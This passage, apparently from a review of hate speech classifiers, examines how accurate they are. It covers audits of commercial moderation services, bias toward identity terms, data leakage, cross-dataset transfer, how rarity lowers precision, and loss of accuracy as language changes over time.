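The 82.4% is a share of flagged comments only. The classifier trained on tweets flagged 1.25% of all comments, and the BERT model flagged 0.43%. Hate speech is very rare in chess comments, so even a classifier with few false alarms would have low precision there, for the reason given in the first section. The figure does not prove that the classifiers relied on chess words. The flagged comments are better evidence because they are full of words like "black", "white", "attack" and "threat". Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh say only that these words may have triggered the classifiers. They also did not test YouTube's system, so Radić's suspicion remains unconfirmed.

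In a much larger study, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The companies may have changed their models since. The four datasets included Civil Comments, which has fairly long comments with mostly explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. Half the texts in each test were hateful.

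| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
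| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Compared with Civil Comments, every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts in SBIC, where the hate is less explicit. Perspective had an advantage on Civil Comments because its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset. Some of the errors come from a badly placed threshold rather than a bad model. Google flagged more than half of the harmless texts in both datasets, and it warns customers in its documentation not to depend on the scores "for reliability or accuracy".

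To check whether the services relied on the names of groups, the researchers changed only the group in a sentence and compared the scores. Terms for most minorities led to higher scores than terms for the corresponding majority. The effect was largest for LGBTQIA+ people. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latin American people mostly lowered the score. Hartmann and colleagues think training data may contain too few hateful posts about this group.

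They also used SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a model's score by hiding words and recording how the score changes. Two of them then sorted a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses by apparent cause. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 6% to 27% of the false alarms, depending on the service. Other false alarms were factual descriptions of a group, replies to hate speech, and reclaimed slurs.

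Implicit hate was the most common wording-related cause of the misses, accounting for 19% to 28% of them. Another 8% to 15% were posts that referred to the target by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar term, which the services apparently did not connect with the group. One would expect this error from a model that flags hate only when it detects a known name for the group. A new insulting name could therefore get through even if the rest of the sentence is plainly hostile.

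These percentages are approximate. The two researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the same errors independently. They were unsure about 12% to 18% of the misses and thought another 7% to 12% were not hateful.

### Why small edits can change a score

The same mechanism makes classifiers easy to evade deliberately. The toy classifier gave "I hate [group]" a score of 0.82, and 2.5 of its sum came from the word "hate". The model attaches that weight to an exact string of letters, so if someone changes the text and the string no longer matches, the sum drops from 1.5 to −1 and the score to 0.27. A person may not notice the change, since people use the rest of the sentence to work out what the writer meant.

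Adding up the evidence from each word creates a further weakness, because words that suggest a post is harmless offset words that suggest it is hateful, even when they are unrelated. But friendly words elsewhere in a post don't make a threat harmless. The audit of commercial services found something like this in ordinary posts, where words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" contributed to misses.

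An edit with a small effect can be enough if the score is already close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, lowering the sum from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the score only from 0.525 to 0.475, but the post is no longer flagged.

Fine-tuned pretrained models are harder to analyse because they do not have one fixed weight per word, but they learn from the same labelled posts and can pick up the same cues. Hosseini and colleagues (2017) showed that small edits could change the scores of an early version of Perspective, and Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) found similar weaknesses in several published hate speech classifiers.

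In the commercial audit, spelling variations explained at most 3% of the misses for any service, and negation at most 4%. This is mildly reassuring about everyday posts but offers little evidence about evasion, because nobody had written the test posts to get past these services. HateCheck, a set of purpose-written test cases, had earlier shown that Perspective had trouble with negation.

Some changes in language are accidental, but people who want to evade a classifier can also adapt to it deliberately. This gives platforms a reason to keep their methods secret, although secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find false alarms. Perspective's developers published more about their training data and results than the other companies did, and Hartmann and colleagues cite this as evidence that some openness is workable.

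### Do better data and pretrained models remove the cues?

Several of these results come from small, lopsided datasets and older models. The evidence only partly supports the expectation that pretrained models, and models trained on larger and more varied data, depend less on single words.

Well-chosen additions to the data do help. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to contain the identity terms that had been most overrepresented in toxic comments. This reduced the differences in false alarm rates between terms, added up over all terms, by 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages made the differences slightly larger, so the benefit came from the choice of passages.

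Performance on the ordinary test set hardly changed, with AUC going from 0.960 to 0.959. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A developer who looked only at AUC would not have known that the original model had a problem or that the new one had less of it.

Hiring more raters helps with individual quirks, which tend to cancel out, but Gardner and colleagues point out that it does not help with biases the raters share. If most raters are unfamiliar with AAE, adding more will make the same mistakes more consistent.

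Another method is to make small changes to existing texts and have people label the results. Gardner and colleagues calculate that, under strong simplifying assumptions, this removes surface cues if the edits change the right label about half the time. They compared two datasets edited this way in an earlier study by Gardner and others. In a set of yes/no questions, edits changed the answer a little under half the time for a typical word, and almost all the correlations between single words and answers became weak enough to be explained by chance. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations were about as strong as before.

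Pretraining alone does not remove the cues. Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, then gave it single words with no context. The 50 words with the highest z for a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 words with the lowest z. The difference was only 2 points for RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, fine-tuned on a dataset about a hundredth of the size. The researchers think the smaller dataset explains this. If so, the model with more labelled data had learned the false patterns more thoroughly.

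This experiment is limited as evidence about moderation because the task was not hate speech detection, single words are an unnatural input, and a model may rely less on a word when it has a whole sentence. In the chess study, the BERT model did better than the older classifier. If the comments that Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh checked are representative, both found roughly 430 hateful comments, but the BERT model raised about a third as many false alarms. Pretraining may not explain the difference, because the two also had different training data. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that the white supremacist forum had shown the BERT model hatred of black people in a wider range of contexts.

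Developers can also change the training procedure. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic posts while discouraging it from using features that indicate African American English (AAE). They report far fewer false positives on AAE text, with little loss of performance elsewhere.

But such fixes had not solved the problem in tools in use several years later. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six well-known methods on YouTube comments, tweets and two sets of interviews, and found bias against AAE expressions in most of them. In the commercial audit, Amazon's BERT-based service was among the most accurate but had the strongest bias against terms for Muslims and Jews. OpenAI's service showed the least bias across groups. Perspective had the smallest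 share of false alarms caused by the mere mention of a group, at 6% compared with at least 15% for the others. Jigsaw's long work on identity terms may be the reason, though the audit cannot confirm this.

These remedies work best when developers already know which cue to correct. Dixon and colleagues started from a list of 51 identity terms compiled by hand, and Xia and colleagues needed a way to recognise AAE. Developers cannot list a word before it exists. Old words with several uses are also difficult, and Dixon and colleagues gave "white" and "black" as examples three years before the chess study.

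## How much accuracy is lost on text from a different source?

Surface cues can raise a classifier's score on a held-out test set, so researchers also use a harder check called cross-dataset testing. They train a classifier on one labelled collection, test it on another, and compare the result with the held-out score.

Suppose a classifier trained on collection A has an F1 of 0.80 on held-out texts from A and 0.60 on collection B. Its score is 25% lower on B, but B may simply be harder to classify. If a classifier trained on B's own labels reaches only 0.65 on B, the one trained on A reaches 92% of that score. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz call the 25% loss "decay" and the 92% "recovery" in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*. The same result can therefore look bad or fairly good, depending on which measure is reported.

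### Scores that were too high to begin with

Some of the largest losses were measured from inflated scores. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two neural networks, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and one by Agrawal and Awekar, whose reported F1 scores were above 0.9 on Waseem and Hovy's dataset of racist and sexist tweets. Arango and colleagues reproduced the scores and found that, for both networks, information from the test tweets had leaked into training.

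Badjatiya and colleagues learned their numerical representations of words from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar balanced the classes by making each hateful tweet appear three times before they split the data. If 85% of the copies go into the training set at random, a hateful tweet in the test set has about a 98% chance of having an identical copy in the training set (1 − 0.15²). A network can classify such a tweet correctly by memorising its copy.

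Arango and colleagues removed the leaks and then made the tests harder. The macro F1 scores were:

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets, with the leak | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Held-out tweets, without the leak | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| Same dataset, only new authors in the test set | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| A different dataset, HatEval | 0.475 | 0.472 |

Both networks found only about 13% of the hateful tweets in HatEval, a dataset from a public competition on detecting hatred of women and immigrants. For Badjatiya's network, 20 points of the 46-point gap between the top and bottom rows came from the leak rather than the change of source. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the held-out tests had three classes and the others had two.

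The test with new authors shows how much the networks depended on the few prolific authors in this dataset. A program that only recognised the two authors who wrote the largest number of hateful tweets would have had a macro F1 of 0.87. When no author appeared in both the training and the test set, the networks' scores fell to about the same level as on the HatEval test or lower, even though the tweets came from the same collection.

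As a remedy, they also tried keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets from another dataset, which left a collection about half the original size. On HatEval, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 for Badjatiya's network and to 0.62 for Agrawal and Awekar's. But 42% of the HatEval tweets are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.59. Agrawal and Awekar's network found 87% of the hateful tweets but also flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones. Macro F1 rose only to 0.52 and 0.54 for the two networks.

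### Losses with pretrained models

Fine-tuned pretrained models seem to lose less accuracy than earlier neural networks. Yin and Zubiaga report that the earlier networks lost around 30 points of macro F1 or more on a new dataset, while BERT lost between 2 and 30 points in a study of four datasets. They warn against ranking models on such figures because the studies used different datasets.

*How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?* (Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner, 2021) compared BERT and the related model ALBERT with two simpler classifiers on nine datasets. According to Yin and Zubiaga's review, BERT and ALBERT tended to transfer best, though a simpler model sometimes did better than BERT. Classifiers for broad categories, such as "toxic" or "offensive", also transferred better than classifiers for hate speech.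 This may be because rude words are fairly good indicators of offensiveness on any platform.

In a larger comparison, *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) combined 13 datasets of English tweets and reduced all the labels to "hateful" and "not hateful". Four pretrained models and one older classifier were trained on single datasets and on all of them together. Models trained on a single dataset usually did best on test tweets from that dataset. After training on one dataset about sexism, BERTweet, a model pretrained on tweets, scored 0.87 on held-out tweets from that dataset but only 0.52 on a second dataset that was also mostly about sexism.

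The study's best model had an average macro F1 of 0.71 over 12 test sets when trained on all the datasets, compared with 0.61 when trained on the best single dataset. The full training data included tweets from all 12 sources, so this does not show how the model would do on a new one, but it does show that variety helps. Training on a varied sample of 1,146 tweets gave an average of 0.64, compared with 0.61 for almost the same number from a single dataset, although the varied sample also had an equal number of hateful and harmless tweets.

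Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. On a dataset about prejudice against East Asian people during the pandemic, BERT's macro F1 was 0.20 after training on its best single training dataset and 0.49 after training on all the training datasets. Flagging every tweet would also score 0.49, because 97% of the test tweets are hateful.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected new tweets from two awareness days in 2022, one for women and one against homophobia. Their best model scored 0.64 on these tweets after training on all the data and 0.71 after training on the small varied sample. The test had only 20 hateful tweets, labelled by one person, so either score could easily change with different test tweets.

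Yin and Zubiaga attribute the losses mainly to unusual spelling and vocabulary, small and biased datasets, and hate expressed indirectly. In one comparison they cite, rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the hateful Wikipedia comments that models missed and in 43% of the missed tweets. Fortuna and colleagues also found that unknown words helped predict how badly a classifier would transfer. Some studies found that a higher share of abusive posts in the training data helped, others found the opposite, and Fortuna and colleagues could not confirm any effect. More data seems to help only a little once researchers control for what the data contain.

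### Did the classifier fail, or did the definition change?

A low score on a new dataset may mean that the classifier never learned to recognise hate speech. It may also mean that the two groups of raters had different instructions. Yin and Zubiaga compared the guidelines for four widely used datasets of tweets:

| Dataset | Who the target must be | Further instructions to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | A minority | A racist or sexist slur is enough |
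| Davidson | A group or its members | An offensive word is not enough without the right context |
| Founta | A person or group, because of an attribute such as race or religion | None |
| HatEval | Women or immigrants | Leave out hatred of anyone else |

Under the HatEval guidelines, a tweet that insults gay men should be labelled "not hateful", because its target is neither women nor immigrants. A classifier that had learned Davidson's definition perfectly would flag the tweet, and the cross-dataset test would count this as an error. If two guidelines disagree about 15% of the texts in a test set, a classifier that follows one perfectly can be at most 85% accurate by the other. This disagreement is part of λ in the error bound discussed earlier.

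The remedy depends on why accuracy fell. Better data or a better model may help a classifier that failed to learn. If the classifier learned a different definition, the operator needs labels or instructions that match its own policy.

Giving all the datasets the same two labels does not solve the problem. In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) point out that raters for some datasets looked only for misogyny, so they labelled racist tweets "not misogynous". That label becomes "not hateful" when researchers merge these datasets with others. Bourgeade and colleagues say the only way round this would be to relabel all the datasets under a single scheme.

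Toraman and colleagues avoided the problem by building new datasets, in which 20 raters applied the same guidelines to 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish. Each set was split equally between religion, gender, race, politics and sport. In English, models tested on a topic they weren't trained on achieved on average 96% of the score of a model trained on that topic. In Turkish, they achieved 92%. Models trained on sport transferred worst, losing 11% of their score in English and 15% in Turkish.

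A change of topic alone seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the definition stays the same. This is good evidence that topic is not the main reason for the much larger losses between published datasets. It doesn't prove that differing definitions are the main reason, because Toraman's tweets also came from the same platform and the same period of about a year, and were collected the same way. The researchers also weighted the score by class size. Only 7% of the English tweets were hateful, so a model could have done much worse on the hateful tweets without the average falling far.

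Bourgeade and colleagues found a similar pattern in existing data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the Founta dataset, which covers hate speech in general. The model scored 0.81 on held-out tweets and 0.83 on Davidson's dataset, which is also general. It scored only 0.51 on the sexism part of Waseem and Hovy's dataset, compared with 0.87 for a RoBERTa trained on that part. The model could evidently handle tweets from a new source when the labels meant roughly the same thing. But different definitions may not explain the whole gap, because the 0.87 may be partly due to some users having written many of the tweets in the dataset.

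Training a classifier on text from the same source as the test set does not guarantee a good score. On HatEval's tweets about immigrants, a RoBERTa model trained on a different dataset, Founta, scored 0.57, while one trained on HatEval scored 0.38. Bourgeade and colleagues suspect this is because HatEval's training and test tweets differ greatly.

Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, trained one BERT model on several datasets. Each dataset had a separate output layer, so it could keep its own definition of hate speech while the shared part of the model could learn what the definitions had in common. They left each of nine datasets out of training in turn and tested the model on it. The joint model did better than every model trained on a single dataset in seven of the nine tests.

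On HatEval, for example, the joint model scored 0.64 without training on any of HatEval's tweets, compared with 0.59 for the best single-dataset model. Adding HatEval's tweets to the training data raised the joint model's score to 0.75. Training on varied sources therefore closed about a third of the gap between 0.59 and 0.75, and closing the rest required labels from HatEval. On Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the joint model did worse than most single-dataset models, which Yuan and Rizoiu attribute to that dataset's very specific labelling.

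They also trained classifiers on each dataset alone and tested them on each of the others. Macro F1 ranged from 0.33 to 0.84, and only two of the 72 pairings scored above 0.7. Both involved the same two datasets, one from Reddit and one from Gab, a social network with a largely far-right user base, with each used once for training and once for testing. The same researchers had built both datasets, so the definitions presumably matched, but the researchers had also used the same list of hateful keywords to find posts.

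Differing definitions probably explain a large part of the losses, but not all of them. When Arango and colleagues tested their networks on new authors, macro F1 fell to 0.44 and 0.35 even though the guidelines had not changed. Those networks had failed to learn what the raters meant by racism and sexism.

### How rarity lowers precision

Most of these test sets contain far more hate than real traffic does. A third of the tweets that Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected were hateful, for example, compared with perhaps 1% or less on a large platform. The first section gave one example of how this lowers precision, and a short formula gives the general case:

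precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here r is recall, f is the false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, and π is the share of posts that are hateful. Take a classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and give it a million posts:

| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
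| 50% | 400,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 18,000 | 82% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 19,900 | 17% |
| 0.2% | 1,600 | 19,960 | 7% |

When 0.5% of the posts are hateful, five flags in six are wrong.

To keep 98% precision on those posts, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 harmless posts. An ordinary test set is too small to check this. On 1,000 harmless posts, a classifier that met the target would usually produce no false positives, but so would many classifiers with rates several times higher.

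### A day on Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on a random sample of tweets. They took all the tweets from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, left out retweets, and drew 20,000 in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three raters labelled every sampled tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

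The researchers tested Perspective, two fairly small prompted language models, and the most downloaded open-source hate speech classifiers for each language. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Ranking tweets at random would score about 0.7%, because that is the share of tweets that are hateful.

Across all models, languages and countries, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets. The same models reached 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, the set of purpose-written test cases mentioned earlier. Perspective's results show how much the loss varied:

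| Sample | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31.4% | 6.5% |
| United States | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| India | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 44.1% | 8.6% |
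| Kenya | 31.6% | 9.1% |

With the best model for each language, average precision was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The figures for single samples are rough because a sample of 20,000 tweets contains only about 40 hateful ones (0.2%).

Part of the fall in average precision from 40% to 9.4% occurs because hateful posts are rarer, which lowers the score even if the model ranks them just as well. But rarity doesn't explain the differences between samples. Only 0.3% of the Nigerian tweets were hateful, compared with 1.0% of the German ones, yet the best model reached 30.9% on the Nigerian tweets and 19.3% on the German ones.

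Many errors came from confusing hateful tweets with merely offensive ones. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the sample. On average, they made up about a third of the best model's 50 highest-scoring tweets. Some neutral tweets with high scores quoted hate speech to criticise or question it. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but the raters could not tell without the rest of the conversation.

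The targets of hate also differed from those in academic datasets. In some samples, up to 66% of hateful tweets targeted political groups, and Tonneau and colleagues give "Greens are vermin" as a German example. A classifier trained on HatEval's definition would be correct not to flag that tweet, so the dispute over definitions affects these results too.

Tonneau and colleagues chose their models in August 2024 and could not test the platforms' own classifiers, which are mostly not public. They conclude that the public models make too many errors to remove posts automatically. The models could help find much more of the hate if people checked what they flagged, but this would take a great deal of work. If 0.5% of that day's 375 million tweets were hateful, the classifier in the worked example would send moderators about 9 million tweets, about 7.5 million of them harmless.

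## How quickly does a classifier fall behind as language changes?

Most of the cross-dataset tests changed several things at once, such as the search terms, the raters and the year. To isolate the effect of time, researchers train a classifier on the older posts in a single collection and test it on the newest. They call this a chronological split.

The usual alternative is a random split, which assigns posts to the training and test sets regardless of date. Suppose users coin an insult in the last month of a long collection and use it in 40 posts. If 70% of posts go to training, 15% to tuning and 15% to testing, a random split puts about 28 of the 40 in the training set and 6 in the test set. The classifier can learn the insult from the 28 and then classify the 6 correctly. In a chronological split, all 40 are in the test set, so the classifier has no labelled examples of the insult to learn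 from.

Testing a classifier on posts newer than its training data matches real use, because nobody can label next month's posts today. A random split puts some of the newer posts in the training set, so its score overestimates how well the classifier will do on future posts. The gap between the two scores is only a rough estimate of the loss caused by time, because the two splits test different posts and one set may be harder.

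### Losses on five datasets

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared the two kinds of split on five datasets. They sorted the abusive and the harmless posts by date separately, so the share of abuse was the same in training and testing. These are the macro F1 scores of fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa models:

| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split | Loss in points |
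|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, English tweets | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | 16.9 |
| Sanguinetti, Italian tweets | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | 9.7 |
| Pereira-Kohatsu, Spanish tweets | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.8 |
| Founta, English tweets | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.5 |
| Jiang, Chinese posts on Weibo | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.7 |

The Chinese dataset covers the longest period but shows almost no loss. Its creators had searched for lasting terms such as "feminism". Waseem and Hovy's search terms included the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose contestants attracted a lot of sexist abuse. That topic appeared only in 2015, and the chronological test set begins in March 2015, so the contestants' names barely appeared in the training data. The classifier missed a tweet calling one of them "such a horrible person", which raters who knew the show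 had labelled abusive. It did better on tweets about the show that also contained a word like "girls".

Most of the errors were abusive tweets that the classifier missed. For a version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 other hate speech datasets, recall on abusive tweets fell from 0.84 to 0.40, while precision rose from 0.83 to 0.88. An operator who reviewed only the flagged tweets would have seen a slight improvement. This model's macro F1 fell by 12.9 points, compared with 16.9 for ordinary RoBERTa. The extra labelled data may have helped, but the comparison would overstate the benefit if any of the 11 datasets overlapped with the test tweets.

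The later tweets don't seem to have been inherently harder to classify. Jin and colleagues also prompted OpenAssistant, a language model they had not trained on these tweets. It scored 0.64 on the random test set and 0.71 on the later tweets, which contained more swearing, and it did better than ordinary RoBERTa on the later tweets. RoBERTa's drop in performance therefore probably came from what it had learned, or not learned, from the older tweets. Some of the drop may reflect the dataset's few prolific authors rather than time, since a random split puts their tweets in both the training and test sets.

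The researchers tried to fix this by deleting words tied to particular topics, mostly names and hashtags from the cooking show. The gap between the two splits narrowed from 12.9 to 9.9 points, but mainly because the score on the random split fell. On the later tweets, macro F1 rose only from 0.747 to 0.750.

### What new labels recover

*Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020), an early study of this problem, grew out of a working system. Contro l'odio ("Against hate") is a website that has mapped hatred of immigrants on Italian Twitter since November 2018. Its classifier was trained on tweets written in 2017 and was still labelling new tweets when the study examined how well such a system performs over time.

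Florio and colleagues fine-tuned AlBERTo, a BERT model pretrained on Italian tweets, to detect hateful tweets. They trained it either on a single month of labelled tweets or on a growing set that covered more of the collection's history. AlBERTo's performance depended heavily on the time between the training and test tweets. With a suitable window of training data, it performed better and needed fewer labelled tweets than an older type of classifier. According to Jin and colleagues' summary, labels from close to the test period helped greatly, but simply adding more labels did not. Franzese and colleagues cite the study for losses of more than 10–15% in macro F1, although Florio and colleagues concentrated on F1 for the hateful class.

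A competition on Italian hate speech in the same year also tested classifiers on data from a later period than their training data. *HaSpeeDe 2 @ EVALITA2020* (Sanguinetti) reports that the best of 14 teams reached a macro F1 of 0.81 on posts of the same kind as the training data, and that the best score on news headlines was 0.77. There was no test from the original period, so these scores don't measure how much accuracy fell over time, but a classifier can evidently still do fairly well on later posts.

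The most detailed figures on how labelled data ages come from *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (Röttger and Pierrehumbert, 2021). Their models predicted which of five political forums on Reddit a comment came from, which is a different task from hate speech detection. Because the forum was the label, no one had to label comments by hand, and they could collect 20,000 for each of the 36 months from March 2017 to February 2020. They fine-tuned one BERT model per month and compared each with a control model fine-tuned on 20,000 comments from across the whole period.

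| Age of the labels | Macro F1 relative to the control |
|---|---|
| Same month as the test | +5.1% |
| 1 month | +1.1% |
| 4 months | −0.5% |
| 8 months | −0.6% |
| 12 months | −2.8% |
| 16 months | −4.3% |
| 20 months | −4.0% |
| 24 months | −4.0% |
| 28 months | −6.9% |
| 32 months | −8.3% |

The figures from four months onwards are averages of the results published for every fourth month. The last two are weak because the second-to-last averages only two tests and the last comes from a single test.

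Most of the advantage of fresh labels disappeared within a month, and the decline after that was slow. But the same-month figure has the same flaw as a random split, because the training and test comments discuss the same news in the same weeks. An operator could not match that figure in practice. The control also has an unfair advantage, because its training data include comments written after most of the test months.

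Röttger and Pierrehumbert then tested whether new unlabelled text could replace some of the new labels. They continued BERT's pretraining on a million news comments, taken from either the test month or the whole period, and then fine-tuned it on labels from the test month. Average macro F1 was 0.461 with text from the test month and 0.460 with text from the whole period, which is no clear gain.

Text from the right month made the model better at predicting hidden words, especially names in the news, such as Brett Kavanaugh, whose nomination to the US Supreme Court caused a political fight in September 2018. However, all five forums discussed the same people, so knowing the names did not help to tell the forums apart. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect newer text to be more useful when a change in language is specific to one class. A new slur might be such a case, but they did not test one.

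### Twenty models on six years of posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) has since tested 20 larger models that people use without further training, including GPT-4o, Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and several sizes of Google's FLAN-T5. It used 3,000 English-language Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022, taken from a Singaporean dataset of online attacks. The prompted models had to label each post "respectful" or "toxic".

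GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too heavily on older associations, such as that between "gammon" and ham, because their training text contains more evidence for those associations.

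The models' training cutoffs are a problem for this explanation. The known cutoffs are all in 2021 or later, and GPT-4o's is October 2023, so GPT-4o could have seen text from all six years. Its falling score therefore does not show how a model handles language from after its training, as a chronological split would.

The mix of posts also changed from year to year. FLAN-T5-small found no hateful posts in any year and apparently labelled everything harmless. For such a model, recall on harmless posts is 1 and precision equals p, the share of posts that are harmless. Its F1 on harmless posts is therefore 2p / (1 + p), which rearranges to:

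p = F1 / (2 − F1)

In 2017 its F1 was 0.67, so about half the posts were harmless and half hateful. The same calculation for the other years gives the last column here:

| Year | GPT-4o, F1 on hateful posts | GPT-4o, F1 on harmless posts | FLAN-T5-small, F1 on harmless posts | Estimated share of hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2018 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 38% |
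| 2019 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 2020 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 32% |
| 2021 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 30% |
| 2022 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 29% |

FLAN-T5-small's score rose from 0.67 to 0.83 although the model behaved the same way every year. A falling share of hateful posts instead lowers F1 for the hateful class, because it lowers precision.

Combining these shares with GPT-4o's two F1 scores gives a recall of about 0.8 in both 2017 and 2022. The model's false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. If both rates had stayed at their 2017 level, the change in the mix of posts would still have lowered F1 on hateful posts from 0.76 to about 0.63, roughly four fifths of the actual fall.

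Some models did get worse at finding hateful posts. By the same calculation, FLAN-T5-large's recall fell from about 0.78 in 2017 to about 0.70 in 2022. This difference could easily be chance, because the published scores for 2017 fit a sample of only about 120 posts.

The study also provides little evidence about concept shift. The dataset appeared in 2023, so raters presumably judged the posts from all six years by recent standards.

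### Replacing a word with a neologism

A second experiment in *Hatevolution* avoids the problem of changing samples. It uses 341 pairs of sentences, in which the second sentence replaces one word or phrase from the first with a neologism of the same meaning. The neologisms date from 2020 to 2023. Some are new terms, such as "long covid", some combine existing words, such as "doomscrolling", and some are old words with new senses, such as "ice" for vehicles with petrol or diesel engines. Since the meaning stays the same, a model should give both sentences the same label.

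Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs. A selection of the results shows why a low rate of changes isn't always good:

| Model | Pairs with a changed label | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 16.0% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.9% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 0.66 |
| Perspective | 2.9% | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 0.48 |
| FLAN-T5-small | 0% | 0.49 |
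| DeepSeek LLM-7b | 0% | 0.25 |

OpenAI's moderation service and FLAN-T5-small never changed a label because each gave every sentence the same one. DeepSeek's model gave a usable answer to both sentences in only about 1% of the pairs. Perspective did best, changing few labels and achieving the highest macro F1.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues report no comparison with familiar synonyms, so the newness of the words may not be what changes the labels. A model that changes its label when "doomscrolling" replaces "browsing" might also do so when "reading" replaces it. The rates of label change were also similar for all three kinds of neologism, at 5% to 7% on average.

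The experiment tests stability better than it tests the ability to recognise new insults, so a model could pass and still miss a newly coined slur. The scores of the models that labelled everything harmless imply that only about 6% of the sentences, or roughly 20 of the 341 originals, were hateful. Terms like "long covid" and "doomscrolling" are also not insults.

### Hard examples and older benchmarks

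Four of the 20 models were versions of RoBERTa trained on successive rounds of examples that people had written to fool the previous version. From the first version to the fourth, macro F1 on HateCheck rose from 0.62 to 0.95. On the Reddit posts it fell from 0.60 to 0.59, and the share of sentence pairs with a changed label rose from 3.5% to 6.5%. The extra rounds evidently did not make the model better at handling ordinary posts from different years.

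Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude more broadly that a high score on a fixed benchmark doesn't predict a high score on their two time-sensitive tests. They ranked the 20 models on four fixed benchmarks and on both time-sensitive tests, then calculated the correlation between rankings for all eight pairs of benchmark and test. The published values range from −0.31 to 0.19, where −1 means opposite rankings and 1 means identical ones.

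Even taken at face value, these figures do not prove a negative relationship, because all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. For HateCheck and the Reddit posts, for example, the interval runs from −0.59 to 0.13. With only 20 models, a correlation must be above about 0.38 or below about −0.38 for the interval to exclude zero.

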